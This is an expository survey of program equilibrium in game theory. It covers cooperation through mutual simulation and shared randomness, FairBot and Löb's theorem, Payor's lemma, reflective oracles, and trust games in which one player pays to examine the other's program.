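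Small deviations give a quick test of an agreement. If *q* is small, a real deviation and a punishment rarely coincide. The deviator sometimes gains while the others keep to the agreement, and about equally often loses by being punished while behaving well. The agreement fails if the gain exceeds the sum of the losses that the other players can inflict one at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 7, a player gains 4 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3 by cooperating with a defector, so mutual cooperation fails. In the standard version the gain is only 1, and mutual cooperation holds. The pirates' agreement passes this test, since a cooperator loses all 10 gold pieces if one other pirate defects, and it fails only because of large deviations.

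Even without shared numbers, these programs improve on Oesterheld's. Suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can either keep them or send them to player 2, which doubles the money to 6. Player 2 then returns either 4 or 2. The players agree that player 1 will always send the money and that player 2 will return each amount half the time, so each expects 3. Oesterheld's program can't detect a breach of the agreed mixture from one move. The new programs can use a schedule in which player 2 returns 4 at every other step. A return of 2 at the wrong step is then clearly a breach, and player 1's program responds by keeping the money. If player 2 is greedy with an extra probability *q*, player 2 expects about (1 − *q*)(3 + *q*), which is less than 3.

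### When the timing of punishment doesn't matter

Without shared random numbers, punishment often comes at the wrong time, when the deviator's real program is behaving well. If payoffs are additively separable, the timing doesn't affect average payoffs, which depend only on how often each move occurs. Cooper and colleagues recover the whole folk theorem for such games, showing that separate random lists are enough to support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the threat point.

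The referee game is additively separable, so its players can cooperate after all. The referee's program fines whichever player defected first in the simulated history, and players 2 and 3 defect once they see any defection. A player who defects with probability *q* gains 5*q* and loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

The standard prisoner's dilemma is also additively separable, so programs with separate lists can reach the payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 that Oesterheld's program could not. Row's program cooperates on a schedule that covers half the probability, and Column's program punishes a defection only at steps where the schedule required Row to cooperate.

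### Running an opponent twice

Better programs exist for some games, including another trust game. Player 1 again has 3 dollars to keep or send, and sending doubles the money, but now player 2 either keeps all 6 or returns 4.

| | Player 2 keeps everything | Player 2 returns 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends the money | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Player 2 gains an extra 4 by being greedy, while player 1 can take away only 2 by keeping the money, so the agreement to send and return fails the quick test. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, and player 1 independently sees greed with the same probability and then keeps the money. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). At *q* = ¼ this is 2.25, more than the 2 player 2 gets by being fair.

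The players can fix this by treating the two sides differently. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4 and runs nothing. Player 1's program runs it twice, on two independent random lists, and sends the money only if both runs return 4. Player 2 now escapes detection with probability (1 − *q*)² and expects

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 2*q*²(3 − 2*q*),

which is below 2 for every positive *q*. The double run does not branch because player 2's program never runs player 1's. When both sides have to watch each other, programs can still take several samples, but only if every sample is at an earlier step than the program that takes it.

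### A limit on all programs that only simulate

Cooper and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of simulation would let the pirates cooperate without shared random numbers. Their theorem covers programs that use their opponents only by running them, and that run them only against each other or against further programs with the same restriction. Without this last condition, a program could run an opponent against a program that compares texts. The response might reveal something about the opponent's text, so this would no longer be pure simulation.

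The theorem also requires that the programs still halt if one player switches to another program that halts wherever the original did. This rules out a program that punishes a wrong move by running forever.

A program's step is the length of the longest chain of runs it starts. A player can always submit a modified program that measures its own step, follows the agreement below some step *t*, and does something else from *t* upwards. An opponent at step *t* or below behaves as before, because everything it runs is at a lower step than its own. Only opponents at step *t* + 1 or above can respond. The agreement is an equilibrium only if some choice of probabilities for the steps makes every deviation of this kind unprofitable. The theorem holds even when opponents can learn the exact mixed strategies used at lower steps, so programs cannot avoid it by taking more samples.

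For the pirates, let *t* be the highest step that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds with probability at least ¾. Suppose pirate 1 defects from step *t* onwards. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets at least 14 × ¾ = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers to deter the deviation. Even if pirate 3 always does, pirate 1 gains by deviating unless pirate 2 also does so with probability at least ¾. Pirate 2 must therefore be at step *t* + 1 or above with probability at least ¾. But pirate 2 could defect from step *t* + 1 onwards, so by the same argument pirate 1 must be at step *t* + 2 or above with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

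The same contradiction arises with only two players in the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 7. If Row defects with a small probability, Column must detect it about 4/3 as often as it happens, and Row must detect Column's defections 4/3 as often in turn. Yet neither program can be more likely to reach a later step than an earlier one. Tennenholtz's programs, which read each other's texts, can sustain both agreements, while these programs that simulate each other cannot.

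Some agreements need unusual probabilities for how many steps back each program looks. Cooper and colleagues describe a government that can stay democratic or become a dictatorship, and 99 citizens who can pay or evade taxes. The government gains 1 by becoming a dictatorship, but loses 100 if all 99 citizens evade, so the citizens must be very likely to notice a takeover. The government must detect rare tax evasion about ten times as often as it happens. If every program stops with some fixed probability at each step, the government would have to look both further and less far back than the citizens, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out the agreement if the government usually runs no other program but occasionally looks very far back, while the citizens nearly always look back exactly one step.

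It is unknown which agreements programs can reach by simulating each other. With two players, the theorem does not rule out an agreement if it meets three conditions. Both players get more than their threat points, and no alternative is at least as good for both. The third condition applies to every pair of strategy switches, one by each player. If each switch is made while the other player keeps to the agreement, the two resulting changes in payoff must add up to a loss for at least one player. Nobody has shown that programs can reach all the agreements that meet these conditions.

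Cooper and colleagues sketch a candidate program that runs its opponents many times at early steps and once at later steps, and checks whether a surprising move was itself a proper punishment. They also offer a conjecture comparing such programs with players who see the same number of samples. The printed conjecture breaks off before its conclusion, but it appears to be that the programs can sustain whatever those players can.

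### Making probabilities readable

Programs would not have to estimate an opponent's probabilities from samples if a single run revealed them. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) build programs that, as Cooper and colleagues interpret them, return the mixed strategies they play. Each program then needs to run every opponent only once. If all the others play their agreed parts, it plays its own, and otherwise it punishes the player who deviated.

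These programs also need shared random numbers in order to stop. A common signal provides one random number for each level of simulation, and a program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one. It can't read which level it is on, because a program that knew its level could behave well only in simulations. When two successive numbers fall below ε, all the programs stop together. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 110 levels on average.

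DiGiovanni and Clifton designed the programs for games with private information. In their main example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. Their programs reveal private information only to players whose own programs reveal theirs and act as agreed. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this gives an approximate equilibrium for every feasible payoff that is individually rational given what each player knows. By deviating, a player can gain at most the game's highest payoff times [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

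But their punishments also use a shared signal, which the deviating program receives, so a punishment that relies on surprise still seems to need random bits hidden from that program.

### Simulating everyone together

A separate device can give all the players the same history, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). Before two AI agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the device obtains their source code, simulates the whole encounter and shows both of them the result. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, the real agents still defect, because an agent that sees a simulation knows that it is in the real game, where its move can't affect the other's.

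The simulated agents therefore get the same device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. Each request to the device fails with a small probability, say 1%, so an encounter has 99 simulations nested inside it on average. An agent who sees 40 of them can't tell whether its own encounter is real or simulated. If both agents cooperate until they see a defection, an agent gains by defecting only if the encounter is real, which is unlikely.

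Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the base game, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply. Some of the resulting equilibria are unfair. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses.

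The programs with a shared list do roughly what this device does, but each runs the simulations itself. With the device, the agents don't need to read each other's code, and they choose their moves after watching the simulations. But they need the simulations to be indistinguishable from reality, and they have to rely on the device to show everyone the same thing.

### Building the shared list from seeds

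Players without an outside source could try to make the shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player write a random string, or seed, into their program. The programs combine the seeds by exclusive-or and use the result to generate a long list of random-looking numbers. As in a jointly controlled lottery, no player alone can bias the combined seed.

A seed of fixed length can generate only finitely many lists, so one of them has the highest step. A program at that step can infer that no other program is simulating it and can therefore defect safely. In the prisoner's dilemma, if all programs defect at the highest step regardless of what they have observed, no program punishes a defection one step below it. The same reasoning applies at each lower step, down to step 0.

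With seeds of 20 bits and ε = 0.1, the highest step would be around 130, and a player could find it by trying about a million seeds. With much longer seeds, the search would be impractical and the highest step would hardly ever occur, so the expected gain from exploiting it would be close to zero. Cooper and colleagues hope this would be enough in practice but leave the details for future work.

One such detail is how to keep a simulated program from detecting that it is in a simulation. If it can read the original seeds in the other programs' texts, it can rebuild the full list and find that the list it received is missing the first few numbers. The simulation would therefore have to change those seeds as well.

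## What happens when programs must predict each other's probabilities?

A program can also work out what its opponent will do by reasoning about the opponent's code, without comparing texts or running anything. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, build such programs from mathematical logic. The simplest, which they call FairBot, follows this rule:

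> Search for a proof that the other program cooperates with me. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms can express facts about programs by referring to each program by its Gödel number. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

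### How two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the rule. Löb's theorem settles which one happens:

If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P", they also prove P.

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of P would make FairBot cooperate, so the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

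Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs, for example because the players wrote them in different programming languages. Let P be the statement "each program cooperates with the other". A proof of P would give each program the proof it needs to cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The programs can even use different axioms if these have enough in common.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A player who submits a program that provably cooperates with FairBot gets 3. FairBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 1.

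Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A real program could search all proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to such limited searches and shows that two of these programs still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

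FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that FairBot does this, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom when it searches for the second proof. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would defect even against its own copy.

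### When the opponent randomises

Suppose that Column's program cooperates with probability 0.95, using a private draw. Because the program sometimes defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects. Column then expects a payoff of only 0.05, while FairBot's owner expects 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85.

FairBot can't prove that Column will make a particular move here, but Column's code still determines the probability of each move. Oesterheld shows how to prove such probabilities by treating the random bits as part of the program's input. For example, his random-stopping program with ε = ⅛ can cooperate immediately if its first three bits are all 0, and otherwise simulate its opponent. Against a constant defector, it defects for seven of the eight possible three-bit strings, so checking all eight proves that it defects with probability ⅞.

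One could therefore change FairBot's rule to "cooperate if I can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least *p*". Two copies would cooperate for certain, by the same use of Löb's theorem. But they would not be in equilibrium for any *p* below 1, because a player could gain by switching to a program that cooperates with probability exactly *p*. The other program would still cooperate for certain, so the player would earn 1 − *p* + 3 = 4 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, that is 3.1 instead of 3.

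The threshold causes no such problem if it matches what the players have agreed. Suppose that Row should cooperate half the time and Column always, for payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. They can submit these programs:

Row's program cooperates with probability ½ if it can prove that Column's program cooperates for certain, and otherwise defects. Column's program cooperates if it can prove that Row's program cooperates with probability at least ½, and otherwise defects.

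Let P be "Row's program cooperates with probability ½ and Column's cooperates for certain". A proof of P would make both programs act this way, so P is provable by Löb's theorem. If Row cooperates less often, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. If Row cooperates more often, Row's payoff falls. Column gets 1.5 by provably cooperating for certain and at most 1 otherwise, so neither player gains by deviating. Programs can therefore use private randomness and still cooperate based on proofs, provided that they can prove the right facts about each other's probabilities.

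### Proofs and random stopping

Oesterheld's random-stopping program also uses random numbers, but he proves, again using Löb's theorem, that ordinary FairBot cooperates with it. Let P be "the random-stopping program cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers are". If P is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the random-stopping program, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move. The axioms therefore prove "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem they also prove P.

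A program from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against the random-stopping program, the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from that program's rule, "cooperate at once or copy".

The original PrudentBot would defect against the random-stopping program. The cautious program in Oesterheld's note is a milder version, which requires the opponent to defect against a constant defector only with probability at least θ. With ε = ⅛, it cooperates with the random-stopping program if θ is at most ⅞. (One of his propositions puts the case of exact equality on the side of defection, but its proof and his final theorem correctly put it on the side of cooperation.)

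He concludes that any two of these four programs are in equilibrium and cooperate, as long as ε is positive and at most ⅔, and θ is at most 1 − ε. This is good evidence that the programs are robust, since they are based on quite different principles. The program that compares texts cooperates with none of them. But the result covers only agreements in which both players always cooperate. FairBot can prove the random-stopping program's move only because the random numbers don't affect that move.

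### Acting on a belief instead of a proof

A program may be unable to prove anything useful about an opponent's complicated code but still have good reason to think the opponent will probably cooperate. Its rule would then be "cooperate if I believe with probability at least *p* that the other program cooperates". This probability measures the program's own uncertainty, and the opponent might not randomise.

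Löb's theorem fails for beliefs of this kind. As Abram Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), people can be confident that their belief about a statement is accurate without thinking the statement is likely. For example, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of rain may be almost sure that they would expect rain only if it were coming.

A result by James Payor looks more promising. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Payor's lemma is that

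if the axioms prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, they also prove *x*.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains it with a group of people, where *x* is "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □*x* → *x* means that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. So if verifying the group's trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, everyone cooperates. The proof is short:

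1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. Therefore □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) implies *x*. With line 2, this gives □*x* → *x*.
4. Since line 3 has proved □*x* → *x*, we also have □(□*x* → *x*), and the assumption now gives *x*.

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, lets □*x* mean "*x* has probability above *c*", where *c* is any fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. The same proof works if the probabilities obey two rules:

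- A provable statement has probability 1.
- If *a* provably implies *b*, then *b* is at least as probable as *a*.

Line 2 needs only the rule about implications, and line 4 needs only the rule about provable statements. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also assumes that anyone who believes both *a* and "*a* implies *b*" believes *b*. This fails when believing a statement means giving it a probability above some threshold. If *a* and "*a* implies *b*" each have probability above 0.9, then *b* is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8. In general, the threshold drops from *c* to 2*c* − 1.

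### Do the two rules ever hold together?

Demski proved the lemma from his two rules but did not prove that a sensible theory could include both. The rules alone are trivially consistent, since one could give every statement probability 1, including false ones. Adding the ordinary laws of probability might produce a contradiction, because some sentences refer to their own probability, such as "this sentence has probability below ½".

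Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, claimed to derive both rules in a logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012 and that was known to be consistent. His derivation assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski replied that this assumption is false. In Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1" must have probability 1, so it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added that his framing was "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of the intuitions behind it.

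An earlier paper, *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022), seems to give Demski the theory he needs. It studies probabilities for sentences that may themselves mention probability. In one of its theories, which Cieśliński and colleagues prove consistent, every provable statement has probability 1. They also show that if "*a* implies *b*" has probability 1, then *b* is at least as probable as *a*. Together these results give both of Demski's rules. The theory rules out the trivial solution because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. The paper does not discuss Payor's lemma or programs, but the lemma follows from its axioms by Demski's proof.

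Their theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom "if a statement has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1", so a program that reasons this way can't assume the axiom holds for its own beliefs. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the corresponding principle for proofs, but the proof of Payor's lemma doesn't, so the lemma still holds.

### From the lemma to cooperation

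Kumar applies the lemma to three programs with different thresholds, for example 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Let E be "all three cooperate". Each program cooperates if it gives more than its own threshold to this statement:

> If E has probability above 0.9, then E is true.

If E has probability above 0.9, all three thresholds are met, so all three programs cooperate and E is true. The lemma assumes this implication, with *c* = 0.9, so E is provable. The programs therefore cooperate for certain, although each would have cooperated on a high enough probability. The argument requires them to share probabilities, since otherwise one program could give E a probability of 0.95 while another gave it 0.5.

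A reader of Kumar's post asked what happens if the programs are less reliable, so that meeting the condition guarantees only that each cooperates with probability above 0.9. Each program then fails with probability below 0.1. These probabilities add up to less than 0.3, so all three programs cooperate with probability above 0.7. The lemma then proves only that E has probability above 0.7 by the programs' own estimates. Demski pointed out that this result is less closely tied to actual cooperation, because it depends on how good the estimates are. This version also comes closest to covering programs that actually randomise.

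These results fall well short of a program equilibrium. The lemma shows only what happens when every program follows the rule, and a player might still gain by submitting a different program. If Row's program cooperates whenever it believes Column will cooperate with probability above 0.9, and its beliefs are accurate, Column can submit a program that cooperates with probability 0.95 and expect a payoff of 3.05. Kumar also notes that no program could compute the probabilities in Christiano's logic. Demski wrote in 2025 that he did not yet know how to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes probabilistic cooperation as something that may or may not work out.

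### The program that does the opposite

In matching pennies, two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly, even in principle, because the loser would have foreseen the result and shown the other face.

A single program can cause the problem if it can get a prediction of its own output. Let M be a program that gets a yes-or-no prediction of whether it will output 1. M outputs 0 if the prediction is yes and 1 if it is no, so every definite prediction is wrong.

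Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the answer be random. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. Theirs takes a program M and a number *p* between 0 and 1, and answers the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always obeys these conditions for programs that finish with probability 1 and output 0 or 1:

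- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any odds.

Each answer is a fresh draw, independent of all the others.

Now suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* were below ½, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, making *r* equal to 1. If *r* were above ½, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, making *r* equal to 0. So *r* must be ½. There is no contradiction in this case because M outputs 1 exactly half the time, which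 allows the oracle to answer at random.

### Why such an oracle exists

The proof resembles Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. It starts with any guess at two lists of probabilities, one for a yes to each question and one for each program outputting 1, and then revises both lists. The revised probability of a yes is 1 if the guessed probability that the question's program outputs 1 is above *p*, 0 if it is below *p*, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

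A program's revised probability comes from looking one step ahead. If the next step is an ordinary calculation, the revised probability is the guessed probability of the state that follows. If the step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, it is the average of the guessed probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the guessed chance of reaching each one. If the program has stopped with an output of 0 or 1, the revised probability is that output.

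A tie allows a range of answers, so one guess can have many valid revisions. Brouwer's theorem, which Nash used, requires a single revision for each guess. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a set of revisions for each guess. The set must be non-empty and contain every weighted average of its members. Also, if a sequence of guesses and a matching sequence of revisions both converge, the limiting revision must be valid for the limiting guess. Some guess is then among its own revisions, and that guess describes a reflective oracle.

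For a finite collection of questions, the oracle's existence also follows from Nash's theorem, provided that the programs consult it only about those questions and only a limited number of times. The proof uses a game in which some players' mixed strategies in equilibrium are the oracle's answers, so any method of finding an equilibrium also finds the answers.

### Players who use the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build programs that maximise expected payoff. Suppose that a player has two moves, 0 and 1, and that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the expected payoffs from the moves, given how the other programs behave. The player's program describes an imaginary coin that shows 1 with probability

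(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. It is greater exactly when move 1 pays more, so the program makes move 1 if the answer is yes and move 0 if it is no. If the two moves pay the same, the oracle may answer at random, and the program then plays a mixed strategy.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let move 1 be heads. Row's imaginary coin shows 1 with the probability that Column shows heads, and Column's shows 1 with the probability that Row shows tails. If either program showed one face more often than the other, its opponent would respond by always showing a single face, and the first program would then have to always show the face it had favoured less. The only consistent answers therefore make both programs show heads half the time.

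Programs of this kind play a Nash equilibrium of the base game exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. Every equilibrium of a base game with rational payoffs also comes from some reflective oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the programs play. In the battle of the sexes, one oracle makes both players choose *a*, another makes both choose *b*, and a third makes them mix independently, with an expected payoff of ⅔ each. No oracle gives them the expected 1.5 each that a shared coin would, because an oracle's answers are independent of each other.

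No real program can consult a reflective oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that for some reflective oracles, but not all, a program can compute guesses that converge to the right answers. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. This assumption is essential because a program that consulted an oracle for a different equilibrium would predict its opponent incorrectly.

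### Accurate prediction does not produce cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that maximise expected payoff with the oracle both defect. Dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, and cooperating then lowers a program's payoff by ¼ whatever the other program does. If move 1 is cooperation, the imaginary coin shows 1 with probability (1 − ¼)/2 = ⅜. This is below ½, so the oracle answers no and the program defects. Each program predicts the other perfectly and gets a payoff of 1 on the original scale.

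These programs compare their own moves while treating the opponent's move as fixed, which philosophers call causal decision theory. Randomness makes their predictions consistent, but it doesn't give either program a reason to cooperate. Ken Binmore, who inspired Howard's program, also regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Two FairBots each get 3 because each program's move depends on what the other program is. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), FairBot is a policy that takes the opponent's program as input. A player choosing a program can still treat the opponent's program as fixed, as Nash equilibrium requires. Against FairBot, a program that provably cooperates earns 3. The oracle-using maximiser earns 1, because it defects whatever FairBot does and so there is no proof that it cooperates. Mutual cooperation doesn't require accurate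 prediction either, since a program that only compares texts can support it without predicting anything.

A program could combine the two ideas by asking the oracle whether its opponent cooperates with probability greater than ½, and cooperating if the answer is yes. If both players submit this program, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and each cooperating half the time are all consistent outcomes. Barasz and colleagues raise a similar problem with earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies respond to each other's outputs and there may be several consistent outcomes or none. The oracle's random answers guarantee at least one consistent outcome here, but not the cooperative one. Two FairBots do cooperate, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and Löb's theorem ensures that the proof exists.

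## Can a program's hidden randomness undermine trust in it?

In most program games, the programs read each other for free and then make their owners' moves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a one-sided version in which Bob submits a program and Alice chooses her own move. Before moving, she may pay a fee to examine the program, and neither Bob nor the program learns whether she has. If she examines it, she makes the move that gives her the highest payoff given what she found.

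In the 2023 model, examining a program reveals the move it is about to make, including the result of any random draw. A year later, Kovařík and colleagues studied a model in which examination reveals only the program's probabilities, as when an opponent can read a program's text but not its private random numbers. This change can prevent cooperation that both players want.

Their main example is a trust game. Bob's program asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does, it can cooperate and split a profit of $40,000 with her equally, or it can defect and keep her money. She can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the payoffs are:

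| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the program, Bob does best to have it defect whenever there is any chance she will trust it. She therefore walks out, and both get 0. Now suppose she can examine it for a fee of 2.

### When Alice can foresee the program's move

Let the program defect with probability *d*. Alice can trust it blindly or examine it and trust it only if it is about to cooperate. She expects

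20(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 20 − 120*d* from trusting blindly, and

20(1 − *d*) − 2 = 18 − 20*d* from examining.

These are equal when 100*d* = 2, so *d* is 2%. An examination saves her 100 whenever the program would have defected, so at that rate its expected saving equals the fee. She expects 17.6 whether or not she examines the program.

If Bob's program cooperates, he gets 20 whether or not Alice examines it. If it defects, he gets 100 if she trusts it blindly and 0 if she examines it. When she examines it with probability *e*, he is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if 100(1 − *e*) = 20, so *e* is 80%. In one equilibrium, therefore, the program defects 2% of the time, Alice examines it 80% of the time, and the expected payoffs are 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob.

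The program has to defect occasionally, because if it always cooperated, Alice would stop paying the fee, and Bob would then gain by having it defect. Walking out also remains an equilibrium. If the program defects at least 90% of the time, Alice gains nothing on average by examining it, so she leaves without doing so.

A lower fee makes the program more reliable without making Alice examine it more often. With a fee of 1, the program defects 1% of the time, and she still examines it 80% of the time. That rate keeps Bob indifferent, and it doesn't depend on the fee because he doesn't pay it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their 2023 paper. As the fee changes, the examiner's probabilities can stay the same, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium may change abruptly.

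They also prove that a cheap enough examination can help both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. They call a game of this kind a generalised trust game. In such a game, both players would do better than in any equilibrium if Bob could publicly bind himself to a single move. (The proof excludes games where Alice has several best replies to one of Bob's moves and he cares which she chooses.)

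### When Alice sees only the probabilities

Now suppose Alice can read the probabilities in Bob's program but can't predict its private draw. If the program cooperates with probability *k*, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is 120*k* − 100, and Bob's is 100 − 80*k*.

Bob could submit a program that always cooperates, but he would be tempted to replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice examined that program, she would still expect 18.8 from trusting it and 0 from walking out, so she would trust it and Bob would expect 20.8. He could lower the rate to 85%, at which Alice would expect 2 from trusting the program, just enough to recover her fee.

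He can even go below that, because Alice has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust. She gains by trusting as long as 120*k* is above 100, so Bob can lower *k* to 100/120, or about 83.3%. There he expects 33⅓ if she trusts the program. (At exactly this rate Alice is indifferent, and Kovařík and colleagues assume that she then does what Bob prefers. Otherwise he could raise *k* very slightly.)

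So if Alice might trust or examine the program, Bob never submits one that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Alice then expects at most 0 from trusting any program he would submit, and at most −2 if she pays to examine it first. She would do better to walk out than to examine, so she never examines. But then, if she might trust the program, Bob gains by making it always defect. Alice therefore walks out, however small the fee.

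Bob loses 20 because his program can hide its random draw. If the rules banned private randomness, Alice could learn the program's move by reading its text, and the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20 would exist again. Bob can't solve this by promising not to use random numbers, because Alice would have to pay for an examination to check whether he had kept his promise.

### The advantage of committing to probabilities

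When Bob chooses 83.3%, he is acting like a leader who commits to a mixed strategy before a follower moves. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* gives an example in which the leader chooses a row:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, U strictly dominates D, so the follower plays L and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to D, the follower prefers R and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to play D with probability 0.51, because the follower still prefers R and the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and the leader expects 2.5 if the follower plays R.

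The follower must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and then committed to U or D, the follower would reply to U with L and to D with R, and the leader's expected payoff would be only 1.5.

This advantage is general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the game without commitment. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in games with certain ties, if the best commitment is a single move, that move and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. So when commitment can give the leader more than any equilibrium does, the leader usually has to randomise to gain the most.

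In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the best commitment efficiently. For each reply the follower could make, their method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that reply optimal for the follower. It then picks the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff. Each of these searches is a linear program, and *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* combines them into one. In the trust game, Alice trusts Bob only if *k* is at least 5/6. Bob then gets at most 33⅓, which he reaches when *k* is exactly 5/6, and he gets 0 if she walks out. His best commitment is therefore to cooperate with probability 5/6.

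But these results assume that the follower sees the commitment. Bob's best commitment leaves Alice with 0 before the fee, so she has no reason to pay to see it. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including some models of competing firms, a small cost of observation makes payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. The leader regains the advantage of committing in models where players are less than fully rational.

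Being able to examine a program can also hurt the examiner. In one game from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, the only equilibrium without examination gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. If Alice can examine Bob's program for free, the game has another equilibrium, in which his program makes a move that would otherwise be strictly dominated. Alice's best reply then gives her 1 and Bob 2.

### Why the folk theorems allow more

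In a program game where both players submit programs, trust is possible even if the programs hide their random draws. Alice could submit a program that trusts Bob's only if his is certain to cooperate, and otherwise walks out. If Bob's program cooperated 99% of the time, Alice's would walk out and he would get 0 instead of 20. Tennenholtz's program likewise punishes any change in the agreed probabilities. The players could also agree on a lower rate of cooperation, down to 83.3%, with payoffs ranging from (20, 20) at 100% to (0, 33⅓) at 83.3%.

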